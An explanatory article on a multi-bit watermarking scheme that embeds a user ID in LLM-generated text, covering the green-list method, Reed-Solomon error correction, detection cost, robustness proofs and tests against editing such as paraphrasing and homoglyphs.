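# Provably robust multi-bit watermarking for LLM-generated text

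## From detecting AI text to tracing who generated it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider adds to the model's word choices during generation. Readers cannot see the pattern, but software with the right secret key can detect it. The first such watermarks were used only to tell machine text from human text. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that lets a provider trace a suspicious text, such as a phishing email, to the account that generated it. The watermark hides the account's ID in the text as a string of bits, which the provider can later read using only the text and the key.

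The nine authors work at the National University of Singapore and Pennsylvania State University. They posted the first version on 30 January 2024, under the longer title *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text via Error Correction Code*, and a fifth on 28 January 2025. The USENIX Security Symposium published the paper in August 2025. Their scheme builds on a 2023 watermark that indicates only whether text is AI-generated.

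### The green-list watermark

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that they add up to 1. The program then either draws the next token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

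Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, insert their watermark between the logits and the softmax. Each step of generation then runs like this:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, and that number seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
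4. The program adds a constant δ, the bias, to the logit of every green token.
5. Softmax and sampling proceed on the altered logits.

The split looks arbitrary, but anyone who has the hash function and the key gets the same green list after the same previous token.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding δ to the green logits multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 for δ = 2. If the green tokens together had a probability of 50% before, they now have 88%. But if one red token had a probability of 99%, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the bias raises the green tokens' combined probability only from 1% to about 7%, and "Obama" still appears 93% of the time. The watermark is therefore strong where many continuations are plausible and nearly absent where only one is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens outright, but it can forbid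 "Obama" after "Barack".

Detection does not require the language model. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and counts the tokens that fall in their green lists. Call that count g and the number of tokens T. A person who writes without knowing the lists will hit a green token with probability γ each time. The expected count is therefore γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)), and the detector measures how far the real count lies above it:

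z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If it contains 140, then z = 40/7.07 = 5.66, a score that unwatermarked text should reach less than once in a hundred million tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z exceeds 4, which for 200 tokens means at least 129 green ones. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) found this rate too optimistic for real text.

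With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and δ = 2, 200-token outputs had 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the outputs exceeded the threshold. Those that didn't were mostly passages in which each token nearly determines the next, typically text the model had memorised.

The green-token count also stays high enough for detection after a good deal of editing. Changing one token can lower the count by two, because each token determines the green list for the next. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens of an all-green, 1,000-token text in the most damaging way. At least 600 green tokens remain, which gives a z of about 6.3, still far above the threshold.

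### Why a yes or no cannot name a user

A z of 5.66 gives the provider good reason to think that its model wrote the phishing email. It gives no hint of the account, because the same key marks the text of every customer in the same way. Researchers call this a zero-bit watermark: it is present or it is absent, and it carries nothing else. (Some papers call it one-bit.)

For some kinds of abuse, detecting that a text is AI-generated is not enough. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims will not check for watermarks, and if a messaging platform checks and bans the bot, the scammer moves to another platform. Once the fraud comes to light, the police or the provider may well have the messages, but a zero-bit watermark does not identify the account that generated them. An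 account ID in the watermark would let the provider cut off the scammer's access or take the matter to court. The provider could instead store everything its model generates and search it, but Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, object that storing user queries would be very expensive and would worry ordinary users who value their privacy.

An obvious way to trace text to a user is to give each user a separate key, but at detection the provider must then test the text against every key it has issued. Cohen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 180 million monthly users for ChatGPT and consider such a search too slow for routine use.

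A multi-bit watermark uses one system for all users and embeds a different message for each. With b bits there are 2^b possible messages, so 20 bits are enough for about a million accounts and 28 bits for 180 million. Spelling out a username takes more bits. Yoo and colleagues estimate about 7 bits per character, or 35 bits for a five-letter username.

Anthropic has so far kept to a zero-bit watermark for its commercial Claude models. The watermark carries no identifying information and cannot be used to trace text to a person, organisation or chat, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) nevertheless see a growing practical need for watermarks that hold user IDs or timestamps in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*.

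### Earlier ways to embed a message

Fernandez and colleagues observe that any zero-bit watermark becomes a multi-bit one if each message has its own key. To read a text, the detector runs the ordinary test once per possible message and picks the message whose key fits best. *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method that hashes the message together with the preceding tokens, so that each message produces its own series of vocabulary splits.

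This makes very good use of the text, because every token is evidence about the whole message, but it requires checking every possible message. A 20-bit message has 1,048,576 candidates, so a 200-token text requires about 210 million look-ups. A 32-bit message has over four billion candidates.

Both teams found ways to reduce the computation. Wang and colleagues hash the messages down to 100 values, which limits the number of vocabulary splits to compute. Fernandez and colleagues generate one list of random numbers for each token and represent message number m by rotating that list m places, so the same list serves all messages. But the list needs at least as many entries as there are messages. With 32-bit messages, the provider would have to generate billions of random numbers for each token while the customer waits for an answer.

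A large set of candidate keys also makes false matches more likely. If a single wrong key has probability p of reaching a given score, the probability that at least one of M such keys reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The z of 5.66 from above is strong evidence when the detector tests one key, but the best of a million keys reaches it by chance in nearly 1% of unwatermarked texts. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of keys. In a simulation extended to 100,000 users, with a threshold set for one false alarm in a million, Fernandez and colleagues identified the source of only about half of the unedited watermarked texts, although they never named the wrong user.

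Yoo and colleagues also object that the hash scrambles the message, so two IDs that differ in one bit have green lists as unrelated as those of any other two IDs. When heavy editing makes a wrong ID score highest, that ID is random, and its bits carry no information about the correct one.

**One or two bits per token.** Yoo and colleagues avoid the search by splitting up the message. At each step the preceding tokens seed the generator as before, but its first output selects a position in the message. The program looks up the value at that position and boosts the list of vocabulary tokens that represents it. If the vocabulary is split into two lists, each token carries one bit. With four lists it carries two, so an 8-bit message needs only four positions, with values from 0 to 3. The detector keeps a tally for every position and reads the value from the list with the most tokens, so longer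 messages add little computation.

This method distributes tokens unevenly across the positions in the message. Qu and colleagues looked at the bits it got wrong and found that many had received very few tokens or none. They trace the problem to word frequency. Suppose the message has 32 positions, so each should get 1/32 of the tokens, or 3.1%. In C4, a large collection of web text, "the" makes up 3.4% of tokens. Whenever "the" is the previous token, the generator selects the same position. That position also gets its normal share of the tokens that follow other words, so it ends up with at least double the share it should get, and the other positions get less.

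In their example of 16 bits and 200 tokens, the number of tokens per bit ranges from 3 to 23. Suppose each token falls on the correct one of two lists 80% of the time, which is about the green rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured. A majority vote among 23 tokens is then wrong less than once in a thousand times, and a vote among 3 tokens about once in ten. If the message is a user ID, one wrong bit is enough to point to someone else's account. As a partial remedy, Yoo and colleagues propose that the detector return a shortlist of likely messages for a person to investigate.

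Packing more bits into each token would reduce the number of positions, but under this method it would also shrink the boosted list. At 8 bits per token, the program would split the vocabulary into 256 parts and push the model towards just one of them at every step. Qu and colleagues reject this because text quality would drop.

Cohen and colleagues encode one bit of the message in each block of text. For an L-bit message, they create 2L keys, one for each possible value of each bit. The program marks a block with the key that matches its bit, and the detector checks which key of each pair is present. They prove that the full message can be recovered if enough blocks of the model's text survive roughly unchanged, even when a user queries the model many times and adapts each prompt to the last answer. A version with additional coding still identifies at least one of the users when several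 splice their texts together. The proofs require an underlying zero-bit watermark that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from ordinary output, a property that a green list with a visible bias lacks.

Qu and colleagues object that when a bit is embedded in one continuous run of tokens, deleting a sentence may delete the bit. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes enough blocks, a number that grows with the message length multiplied by a security parameter and which only a long document can supply. Twenty bits spread over 200 tokens leave ten tokens for each bit, fewer than most sentences contain.

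### What Qu and colleagues set out to do

Four goals follow from these failures. Capacity means the message is long enough to hold a real user ID. Correctness means the detector recovers the exact message from unedited text with probability at or near 1. Robustness means the detector does the same for edited text, as long as the edit distance from the original stays below some limit η. Edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Efficiency means embedding and reading the message are both fast.

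The definitions of correctness and robustness start from text that contains a message. Neither restricts what the detector returns for human-written text, which a provider scanning arbitrary text will often encounter.

The paper's April 2024 abstract focuses on error-correcting codes and reports a result for 12-bit messages, while the 2025 abstract leads with how the scheme assigns tokens to parts of the message and gives its main result for 20 bits. The final design uses both. It splits the message into short groups of bits, called segments, and tries every possible value within each segment, which keeps the search small. A Reed-Solomon error-correcting code then repairs a limited number of segments that the detector has misread.

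## Embedding a message and reading it back

Qu and colleagues combine two earlier methods. Each token carries one segment of the message, as in the scheme of Yoo and colleagues, which gives each token one to three bits. The green list depends on the segment's value, and the detector tries every possible value, as in the schemes that search through every message, but it searches only one segment at a time.

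Longer segments spread the tokens more evenly. In the paper's example of 16 bits and 200 tokens, single bits received between 3 and 23 tokens each. Grouping the bits in fours gives segments with 48, 56, 48 and 48 tokens, and each token is evidence about all four bits of its segment. The segment's value is an input to the hash function that seeds the green list, so the list always holds half the vocabulary, however many bits the segment has.

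### Choosing the error-correcting code

Before generating text, the provider chooses a Reed-Solomon code. An (n, k, t) code turns k segments into n and recovers the original k if at most t of the n are wrong.

The code treats the k segments as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at n different points. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with 2^m elements, so each value is also an m-bit segment. With k = 4, the polynomials have degree at most three, so two different ones agree at no more than three points. If n = 6, any two encoded messages therefore differ in at least three segments. If the detector misreads one segment, its result differs from the correct encoded message in one segment and from every other encoded message in at least two, so the decoder can find the correct one. With two wrong segments, the decoder may find no message close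 enough, or may return the wrong one. In general, t, the number of wrong segments the code can always correct, is (n − k)/2, rounded down.

For a message of b bits, Qu and colleagues choose the code by four rules:

1. km = b, so that k segments of m bits hold exactly the message.
2. k/n is at least 0.6, which limits the number of extra segments.
3. t/n is at least 0.15, so that the code can repair a reasonable share of the segments.
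4. Among the codes that remain, n is as small as possible.

For 20 bits, only the (6, 4, 1) code with 5-bit segments passes. Five 4-bit segments would also hold the message, but the code would need seven segments in total to repair one, and 1/7 is just under the 0.15 minimum.

A small n is preferable because the text has a fixed number of tokens, so each extra segment leaves fewer for the others. In a text of 200 tokens, six segments get about 33 tokens each. Eight segments would allow two repairs but get only 25 tokens each. Qu and colleagues compared several codes at 16, 20, 24 and 32 bits by match rate, the share of watermarked texts from which the detector recovers the whole message without error. The code their rules select had the highest match rate at all four message lengths, and codes with more redundancy often did worse.

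The smallest n is not always best, though. For a 16-bit message, the rules select a (6, 4, 1) code with 4-bit segments. A (4, 2, 1) code with 8-bit segments has fewer segments, but the rule on k/n excludes it. It would put 32 bits into the text instead of 24, and its match rate was lower.

Reed-Solomon codes suit this watermark because they correct errors by segment. When the detector misreads a 5-bit segment, it typically gets two or three of the bits wrong, but this counts as a single error in a Reed-Solomon code. In a binary BCH code, a common alternative, each wrong bit uses up some of the code's capacity to correct errors. When Qu and colleagues substituted a BCH code, the match rate fell from 98.8% to 95.2% for 12-bit messages and from 94.0% to 60.0% for 32-bit ones.

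### Dividing the vocabulary among the segments

During generation, the previous token determines which segment the next token will carry, so the provider needs a table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to a segment. A plain hash function would again select some segments more often than others, because they happen to get the most common words. Having only six segments reduces this imbalance, since "the" makes up 3.4% of tokens and an equal share for each segment is 16.7%. Qu and colleagues reduce it further by using each token's frequency in natural text.

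Ideally, the frequencies of the tokens assigned to each segment would add up to the same total. Finding the most even division of a long list of numbers is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The method therefore simplifies the problem by shuffling the vocabulary with the secret key and cutting the shuffled list into n consecutive groups, one per segment. Only the positions of the cuts remain to be chosen.

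The best cuts minimise the sum of the squared group totals. The totals add up to 1, so this sum is smallest when they are equal. For example, five tokens with frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15, in their shuffled order, can be split into two groups with one cut. A cut after the second token gives totals of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.50. A cut after the third gives totals of 0.6 and 0.4, whose squares add up to 0.52.

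Dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones, finds the best cuts for a whole vocabulary. Let p′_u be the frequency of the token at position u in the shuffled list, and let D(i, j) be the smallest sum of squares for the tokens from position 0 to position i in j groups. If the last group starts at position ℓ, the tokens before it must form the best possible j − 1 groups. So:

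D(i, j) = min over ℓ of [ D(ℓ − 1, j − 1) + (p′_ℓ + … + p′_i)² ]

The running time grows with the number of segments, n, times the square of the vocabulary size. For six segments and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 6 billion steps, but the provider computes the table only once for each code.

The balanced table raised the match rate by 2 percentage points at 20 bits and by about 5 at 32 bits, compared with the plain assignment. But it balances the segments only for typical text. A 200-token answer that keeps repeating a chemical name will still give extra tokens to the segment that name belongs to.

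### Generating the text

The provider uses the code to encode the user's message as a list E of n segments. At each step of generation, the program looks up the previous token in the table to get a segment number, p. It then computes a seed, hash(key, previous token, E[p]), where E[p] is the value of segment p. As in the zero-bit watermark, the seed selects the green list, here half the vocabulary, and the program adds δ to the green logits before choosing the next token. Anyone who doesn't know the key can only guess which tokens are green.

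Qu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the 8-bit message 01100011, leaving out the error-correcting code. They split the message into four segments, 01, 10, 00 and 11, which have the values 1, 2, 0 and 3. The text so far is "Matt sat on the". The four candidates for the next token are "chair" with a logit of 2.2, "couch" with 1.7, "floor" with 1.0, and a fourth token with −1.9.

The previous token, "the", belongs to segment 1, which is the second segment because numbering starts at 0. Its value is 2. The program hashes the key, "the" and 2, and the resulting green list contains "floor" and "couch". Adding δ = 2 raises their logits to 3.0 and 3.7, while "chair" stays at 2.2. The program picks "couch" because it has the highest logit.

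### Reading the message

The detector needs the text, the key, the table and the choice of code. For each token, it looks up the segment of the previous token, rebuilds the green list for every value the segment could have, and adds one to the count of each value whose list contains the token. It then takes the value with the highest count in each segment, and the Reed-Solomon decoder turns these n values back into the message.

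In the example, the detector finds "couch" after "the" and tries all four values of segment 1. The value 2 gets a point because its green list contains "couch". Each of the other three values has its own unrelated green list with a one-half chance of containing "couch", so one or two of them will probably get a point as well. A single token is therefore weak evidence, but over many tokens the correct value gets a point nearly every time, while each wrong value gets one only about half the time.

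By default, the experiments embed a 20-bit message in 200 tokens using the (6, 4, 1) code. Each of the six segments has 32 possible values and about 33 tokens. The detector keeps 192 counts and performs 32 green-list checks per token, or 6,400 for the whole text. Searching through every 20-bit message would take about 210 million checks.

Without the code's extra segments, the detector compares k·2^(b/k) candidates, while a full search compares 2^b. With k = 4, that is 128 candidates instead of 1,048,576 for a 20-bit message, and 1,024 instead of 4.3 billion for a 32-bit message. With the code, the detector reads six segments instead of four, which raises 128 to 192 and 1,024 to 1,536.

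The choice of k sets the trade-off between accuracy and speed. With k = 1, the method becomes the full search. With k = 2, a 20-bit message has 2,048 candidates, and each segment gets half of the text as evidence. With k = 10, there are only 40 candidates, but each segment gets a tenth of the text, and even less once the code adds more segments.

### Accuracy and speed

Qu and colleagues compared their watermark with four earlier ones on 200-token texts. They wrote their own version of Cohen and colleagues' block-based scheme because its code had not been published. The times are for reading the message from one text, and the 32-bit times for the two full searches are estimates.

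| Scheme | Match rate, 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits | Time, 20 bits | Time, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues (full search) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.0% | not run | 5.04 s | 29,000 s |
| Wang and colleagues (full search) | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% | not run | 3.14 s | 8,300 s |
| Cohen and colleagues (one bit per block) | 93.2% | 88.8% | 78.4% | 65.6% | 27.2% | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |
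| Yoo and colleagues (one to three bits per token) | 86.4% | 73.6% | 49.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 0.10 s | 0.6 s |

The advantage over the scheme of Yoo and colleagues is large at every message length and grows as messages get longer. Part of the gap comes from counting a message with one wrong bit as a complete failure, which is the right measure for tracing a user. At 20 bits, their scheme gets 94.7% of individual bits right but only 49.2% of whole messages.

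The segment scheme's advantage over methods that search every possible message depends on the message length. At 20 bits, the method of Fernandez and colleagues is slightly more accurate and takes five seconds, which is easily acceptable for an investigator with one phishing email. At 24 bits it takes 110 seconds, compared with 0.18 for the segment scheme, and at 32 bits it would take about eight hours. For a provider that scans many texts, the difference would matter at much shorter message lengths.

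A newer watermark, described in *Look It Up* (2026), also reduces the computation needed for the full search. Its detector still considers every possible ID, but it compares the text with a precomputed list of clearly distinct codewords, and each comparison takes very little computation. The scheme recovers 24-bit messages at a very high rate from texts as short as 127 tokens in most settings, and at 200 tokens it matches or beats existing schemes. A variant for longer messages needs no precomputed list, but is less accurate and less robust.

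Qu and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, Guanaco-7B and Falcon-7B, all 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from OpenGen, C4 news and a collection of student-style essays. The match rate stayed above 90% for messages of up to 32 bits on every model and prompt collection. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 gave similar results.

### How strong the bias is, and what it does to the text

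These match rates depend on a strong bias. The default is δ = 6 with greedy decoding, so a red token can appear only if its original logit is more than 6 above that of the best green token, meaning it was originally over 400 times as likely. With δ = 2, the threshold would be about 7 times. Two forms of random sampling at δ = 6 gave nearly the same match rate.

A strong bias helps because each segment has few tokens. With 33 tokens, each of the 31 wrong values matches 16 or 17 on average, but the highest count among them is typically about 22. Suppose 80% of the tokens are green for the correct value, roughly the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured at δ = 2. The correct value then averages 26 matches, and by the binomial distribution at least one wrong value ties with it or beats it in about one segment in ten. If 90% are green, this happens in fewer than one segment in 300.

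At the 80% rate, the error-correcting code might make the message slightly harder to recover from unedited text. Without the code, the message would have four segments of 50 tokens. The detector would misread about 2% of segments, so it would get all four right in 93% of texts. With the code, the detector reads six segments of 33 tokens and gets at most one wrong in about 89% of texts. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent and evenly spread, which real text does not guarantee, but it fits the finding that more redundancy often lowers the match rate.

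A strong bias also interferes more with the model's choice of words. When "Obama" should follow "Barack", a bias of 2 raises the green tokens' combined probability from 1% to only 7%, but a bias of 6 raises it to 80%. With greedy decoding at that bias, the model still picks "Obama" unless a single green token had a probability of at least 0.25% before the bias was added.

A distortion-free watermark, which preserves the model's probabilities exactly, would avoid this. But Qu and colleagues concluded that one such multi-bit scheme, by Boroujeny and colleagues, cannot hold long messages. The scheme encodes the message as a small shift in how it turns random numbers into tokens, and the shifts for two 20-bit messages with adjacent numerical values are almost identical. Qu and colleagues calculate that two such messages would produce the same 200-token text 99.35% of the time, and then no detector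 could tell them apart.

"Provably robust multi-bit watermarking for LLM-generated text" used perplexity to measure how much its watermark degraded the text. Perplexity is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily, and here it was calculated with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. For Falcon's texts, most values lay between 6 and 10 without the watermark and between 6.5 and 10.5 with it. The length of the message made almost no difference, as expected when the green list always covers half the vocabulary.

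They also asked 25 people to rate 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked texts from LLaMA-2-7B on a scale from 1 to 5, with two ratings per text. They report that the loss of quality was subtle by these ratings too.

Both results suggest that ordinary readers would not notice the watermark in text of this kind, but the rating study is small and could easily miss a true difference of a tenth of a point. Neither test measures factual accuracy. A wrong name or date in an otherwise fluent paragraph barely changes its average perplexity, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice it. Names and dates often have only one right token, and a strong bias can push the model to a different one. The texts were continuations of news, essays and similar prose, where many wordings are acceptable, so the results are weak evidence about quality in code or mathematics.

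## How many edits the message survives

People often edit a model's text before they use it, either to improve it or to hide where it came from. Qu and colleagues prove that the embedded message survives a limited number of edits. For each generated text, they compute how many token edits it can take before the chance of misreading the message exceeds 0.1%. For 20-bit messages in 200-token texts, the average is 17 edits, or 8.5% of the tokens. They were the first to prove such a limit, measured in edit distance, for a multi-bit language-model watermark.

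### What one edit changes

Each token's segment and green lists depend on the token before it, so the detector's evidence consists of pairs of neighbouring tokens. An edit can therefore affect the message only through the pairs it removes and creates.

In "Matt sat on the couch", replacing "on" with "near" removes the word pairs "sat on" and "on the" and adds "sat near" and "near the". Deleting "on" removes the same two pairs and adds one, "sat the". Inserting "down" after "sat" removes one pair, "sat on", and adds two, "sat down" and "down on". Each edit removes at most two pairs and adds at most two, so η edits remove at most 2η pairs and add at most 2η.

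The proof uses these maximum figures, although real edits often remove fewer pairs. Replacing ten neighbouring tokens removes only 11 pairs, while replacing ten scattered tokens removes 20.

Removing a pair usually lowers the correct value's score by one point, because most pairs in a watermarked text are green for that value. Adding a pair does less harm. An editor without the key can't choose a red pair on purpose, so the new pair has a 50% chance of being green for the correct value, the same as for any wrong value.

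### The chance of misreading one segment

Suppose a segment has c pairs, of which d are green for the correct value. The edits remove y of the segment's pairs and add x new ones. The correct value's count then changes from d to

d′ = d + X − Y

Here X is the number of green pairs among the added ones, and it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in x coin tosses. Y is the number of green pairs among the removed ones, and it follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of green items among y drawn without replacement from c items, d of them green.

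The segment now has c + x − y pairs. Each wrong value matches each pair with probability 1/2, so its count, Z, follows Binomial(c + x − y, 1/2). A segment of m bits has 2^m − 1 wrong values, and the correct value has to beat all of them. The probability that it does is

f(x, y, c, d) = Σ over d′ of P(d + X − Y = d′) · [1 − P(Z ≥ d′)]^(2^m − 1)

The expression in square brackets is the probability that one wrong value stays below d′, and the exponent extends it to all the wrong values. The formula is slightly pessimistic because it counts every tie as a failure, although the detector will sometimes pick the correct value from a tie.

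Two examples with assumed green counts show how sharply this probability changes. Both use the default code, with six 5-bit segments of 33 pairs each.

In the first example, 30 of the 33 pairs in every segment are green. Before any editing, a given wrong value reaches 30 matches about 7 times in 10 million. There are 31 wrong values, so the detector misreads the segment about 2 times in 100,000.

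Seventeen scattered replacements remove 34 pairs and add 34. If these are spread evenly, each of the six segments loses five or six pairs and gains the same number. In a segment where six pairs are replaced, the correct value loses between five and six green pairs on average and gains three, so its count falls to about 27.5. The detector misreads such a segment about 1.0% of the time, or 0.5% if only five pairs are replaced. It misreads at least one of the six segments about 5% of the time, but the Reed-Solomon code can repair one wrong segment. The message is therefore lost only if two or more are wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

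In the second example, the text is unedited but only 23 of the 33 pairs (70%) are green, as might happen with a weaker bias or a very predictable text. A given wrong value now scores at least as high as the correct one 1.8% of the time, and at least one of the 31 wrong values does so 42% of the time. The detector gets five or six segments right, and so recovers the message, in only 20% of such texts. Breaking ties at random raises this to 39%.

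A watermark can be easy to detect even when the user ID in it is unreadable. A zero-bit test on an equally green text would find 138 green pairs out of 198, which gives a z of 5.5, comfortably above the usual threshold of 4. That test uses all 198 pairs to check a single key. To read the message, the detector has to pick the correct value out of 32 using only the 33 pairs in each segment, and it has to succeed in at least five of the six segments.

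### From one segment to the whole message

Real segments differ in their numbers of pairs and green pairs, and edits do not spread evenly among them. Qu and colleagues therefore add the segments to the calculation one at a time. They write p_i^(k)(x, y) for the probability that exactly i of the first k segments are wrong after edits add x pairs to those segments and remove y. For one segment, this follows directly from f:

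p_0^(1)(x, y) = f(x, y, c₁, d₁)  and  p_1^(1)(x, y) = 1 − f(x, y, c₁, d₁)

When segment k joins the calculation, some of the changed pairs belong to it. Each added pair lands in segment k with probability 1/k, so the number of added pairs there, x_k, follows Binomial(x, 1/k). The number of removed pairs there, y_k, is hypergeometric, as if someone had drawn y pairs at random from the first k segments. Let f_k be the probability that segment k is right after these changes, as given by f. The earlier segments share the remaining x′ = x − x_k added pairs and y′ = y − y_k removed pairs. Then:

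p_i^(k)(x, y) = Σ over x_k and y_k of P(x_k) · P(y_k) · [ f_k · p_i^(k−1)(x′, y′) + (1 − f_k) · p_(i−1)^(k−1)(x′, y′) ]

The f_k term covers the case where segment k is right and all i errors are in earlier segments, and the 1 − f_k term covers the case where segment k and i − 1 earlier segments are wrong. For i = 0, only the f_k term remains.

The code can repair t wrong segments out of n. Qu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 adds up the probabilities of 0 to t errors and subtracts the total from 1. For any text within edit distance η of the original:

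P(wrong message) ≤ 1 − Σ from i = 0 to t of p_i^(n)(2η, 2η)

The robust bound is the largest η for which the right-hand side is at most α, and Qu and colleagues set α = 0.001. In the example with 30 green pairs per segment, 17 evenly spread edits bring the failure rate to about that level. Random placement puts more edits in some segments than in others, which raises the rate, so the example's bound would be a little below 17. The average bound in the experiments was 17, so those texts probably had slightly more green pairs per segment than the example.

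The average bound was similar for all three models and all three prompt collections. It falls as messages get longer, because a longer message needs more segments or more values per segment.

A program uses binary search to find the bound for one text in a few seconds. The search starts from zero edits but never checks whether zero meets the 0.1% limit, so a result of 0 can mean that the message is unreliable even in the unedited text.

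The provider can compute the bound only after generating the text, because the calculation needs the actual counts c and d. It could then regenerate any answer whose bound is low, with each check taking a few seconds of computing. The bound is less useful to an investigator who later receives an edited copy, because without the original they can't tell whether the copy is 5 edits away from it or 50.

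### What the proof relies on

Qu and colleagues state one assumption, that an editor cannot predict the hash function's output. They also show that, with 128-bit hash outputs, an attacker who tries 2^64 keys has a probability of about 2^−64 of finding the secret key.

But an editor who knows which pairs are probably green can do targeted damage without the key. If an account always carries the same ID, the green list after a given token is the same in every answer the account receives, so a user who collects many answers could look for pairs that appear unusually often. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two published attacks that estimate green lists in this way for zero-bit watermarks. An editor with such an estimate could remove mainly green pairs and add mainly red ones, and the coin-toss probabilities in f would no longer apply.

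Guo and colleagues observe that earlier robustness proofs mostly cover generic edits and rarely attackers who understand the watermark. Their multi-bit scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and puts the message into the random numbers used for sampling. Their analysis includes attackers who know the method but not the key. If the attack stays below a certain strength, the chance of misreading each bit falls exponentially with the length of the text.

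The scheme hashes the value of one segment of a user's ID at a time, so two accounts with the same value in a segment share the green lists for that segment. Someone with enough accounts could in principle learn the lists for each value in another user's ID. Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can forge another user's ID because the hash outputs for different IDs are unrelated, but this treats the whole ID as the hash input, and their proof does not rule out the attack.

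The recursion also relies on edits falling on the segments at random, which Qu and colleagues do not list as an assumption. An editor can violate it without knowing anything about the watermark. Suppose someone deletes every "the" from a 200-token text. At the word's usual frequency of 3.4%, they make about seven deletions, which remove 14 pairs. Every pair that begins with "the" belongs to the same segment, so that segment loses about eight pairs, whereas random edits would remove two or three from each segment. The code can repair one badly damaged segment, but an editor who also removes another common word may damage a second.

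Finally, the binomial distribution for Z treats the pairs in a segment as independent, but the hash function gives the same output each time a pair repeats. If "of the" occurs five times in a segment, a wrong value whose green list contains "the" after "of" gets five matches. In a segment of 33 pairs where one pair occurs five times, a wrong value is almost five times as likely to reach 26 matches as the formula implies. Repetitive text therefore has a higher failure rate than the theorem gives.

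The theorem thus covers a simplified model of editing. It is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone who doesn't know the green lists makes scattered changes to varied prose, but it does not guarantee that an attacker needs at least 17 edits to destroy the message.

### The stronger guarantee for a zero-bit watermark

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that holds for every possible choice of edits. Its zero-bit watermark uses one fixed green list for the whole text, so replacing a token can lower the green count by at most one. The proof only has to count how many green tokens the edits can remove, so it needs no assumption about where the edits fall or what the editor knows.

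They prove a similar guarantee for the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose green list depends on the previous token. Each edit can therefore destroy two green pairs, so the watermark tolerates about half as many edits.

In the example text, 180 of 198 pairs are green, and at least 128 must stay green to keep z above 4. The watermark therefore survives any 52 replacements with a fixed list, or any 26 with a list that depends on the previous token. As a rough comparison, the guarantee for reading a message such as a user ID from an equally green text is weaker. Its bound is just under 17 edits, and it holds only if the edits fall at random.

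A fixed list is easier for an attacker to learn. Zhao and colleagues tested an editor who knew the entire list and replaced green tokens with red synonyms wherever possible. The probability that a watermarked text scored higher than an unwatermarked one fell from 100% to 84%. The edits also damaged the text, raising its average perplexity from 45 to 193.

The fixed list also did better when ChatGPT paraphrased the text. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, its detector found 87% of the paraphrased texts from one prompt collection, compared with 57% for the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Neither guarantee covers this case well because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can easily have another model rewrite a text, which changes many tokens but keeps the meaning.

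### Tests on edited text

Qu and colleagues tested their watermark with six kinds of editing: deleting words, adding words, replacing words with synonyms, copy-paste, homoglyphs and paraphrasing. Copy-paste mixes the watermarked text with text from another source. Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Swapping one for the other is invisible to a reader but changes how the software splits the word into tokens. The first four kinds of editing changed 10% of the tokens, or about 20 in a 200-token text.

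The detector recovered the whole message from 97.6% of unedited texts. After copy-paste, it did so for 90.0% of texts, compared with 32.4% for the scheme of Yoo and colleagues. After word deletion, its lead over that scheme was about 60 percentage points.

The error-correcting code helped much more on edited text than on unedited text. After homoglyph substitution, the match rate was 86.4% with the code and 73.6% without it. The code added about 10 percentage points after synonym replacement and word deletion. Paraphrasing was the hardest test, and the code added 18 points, bringing the match rate to about 80%.

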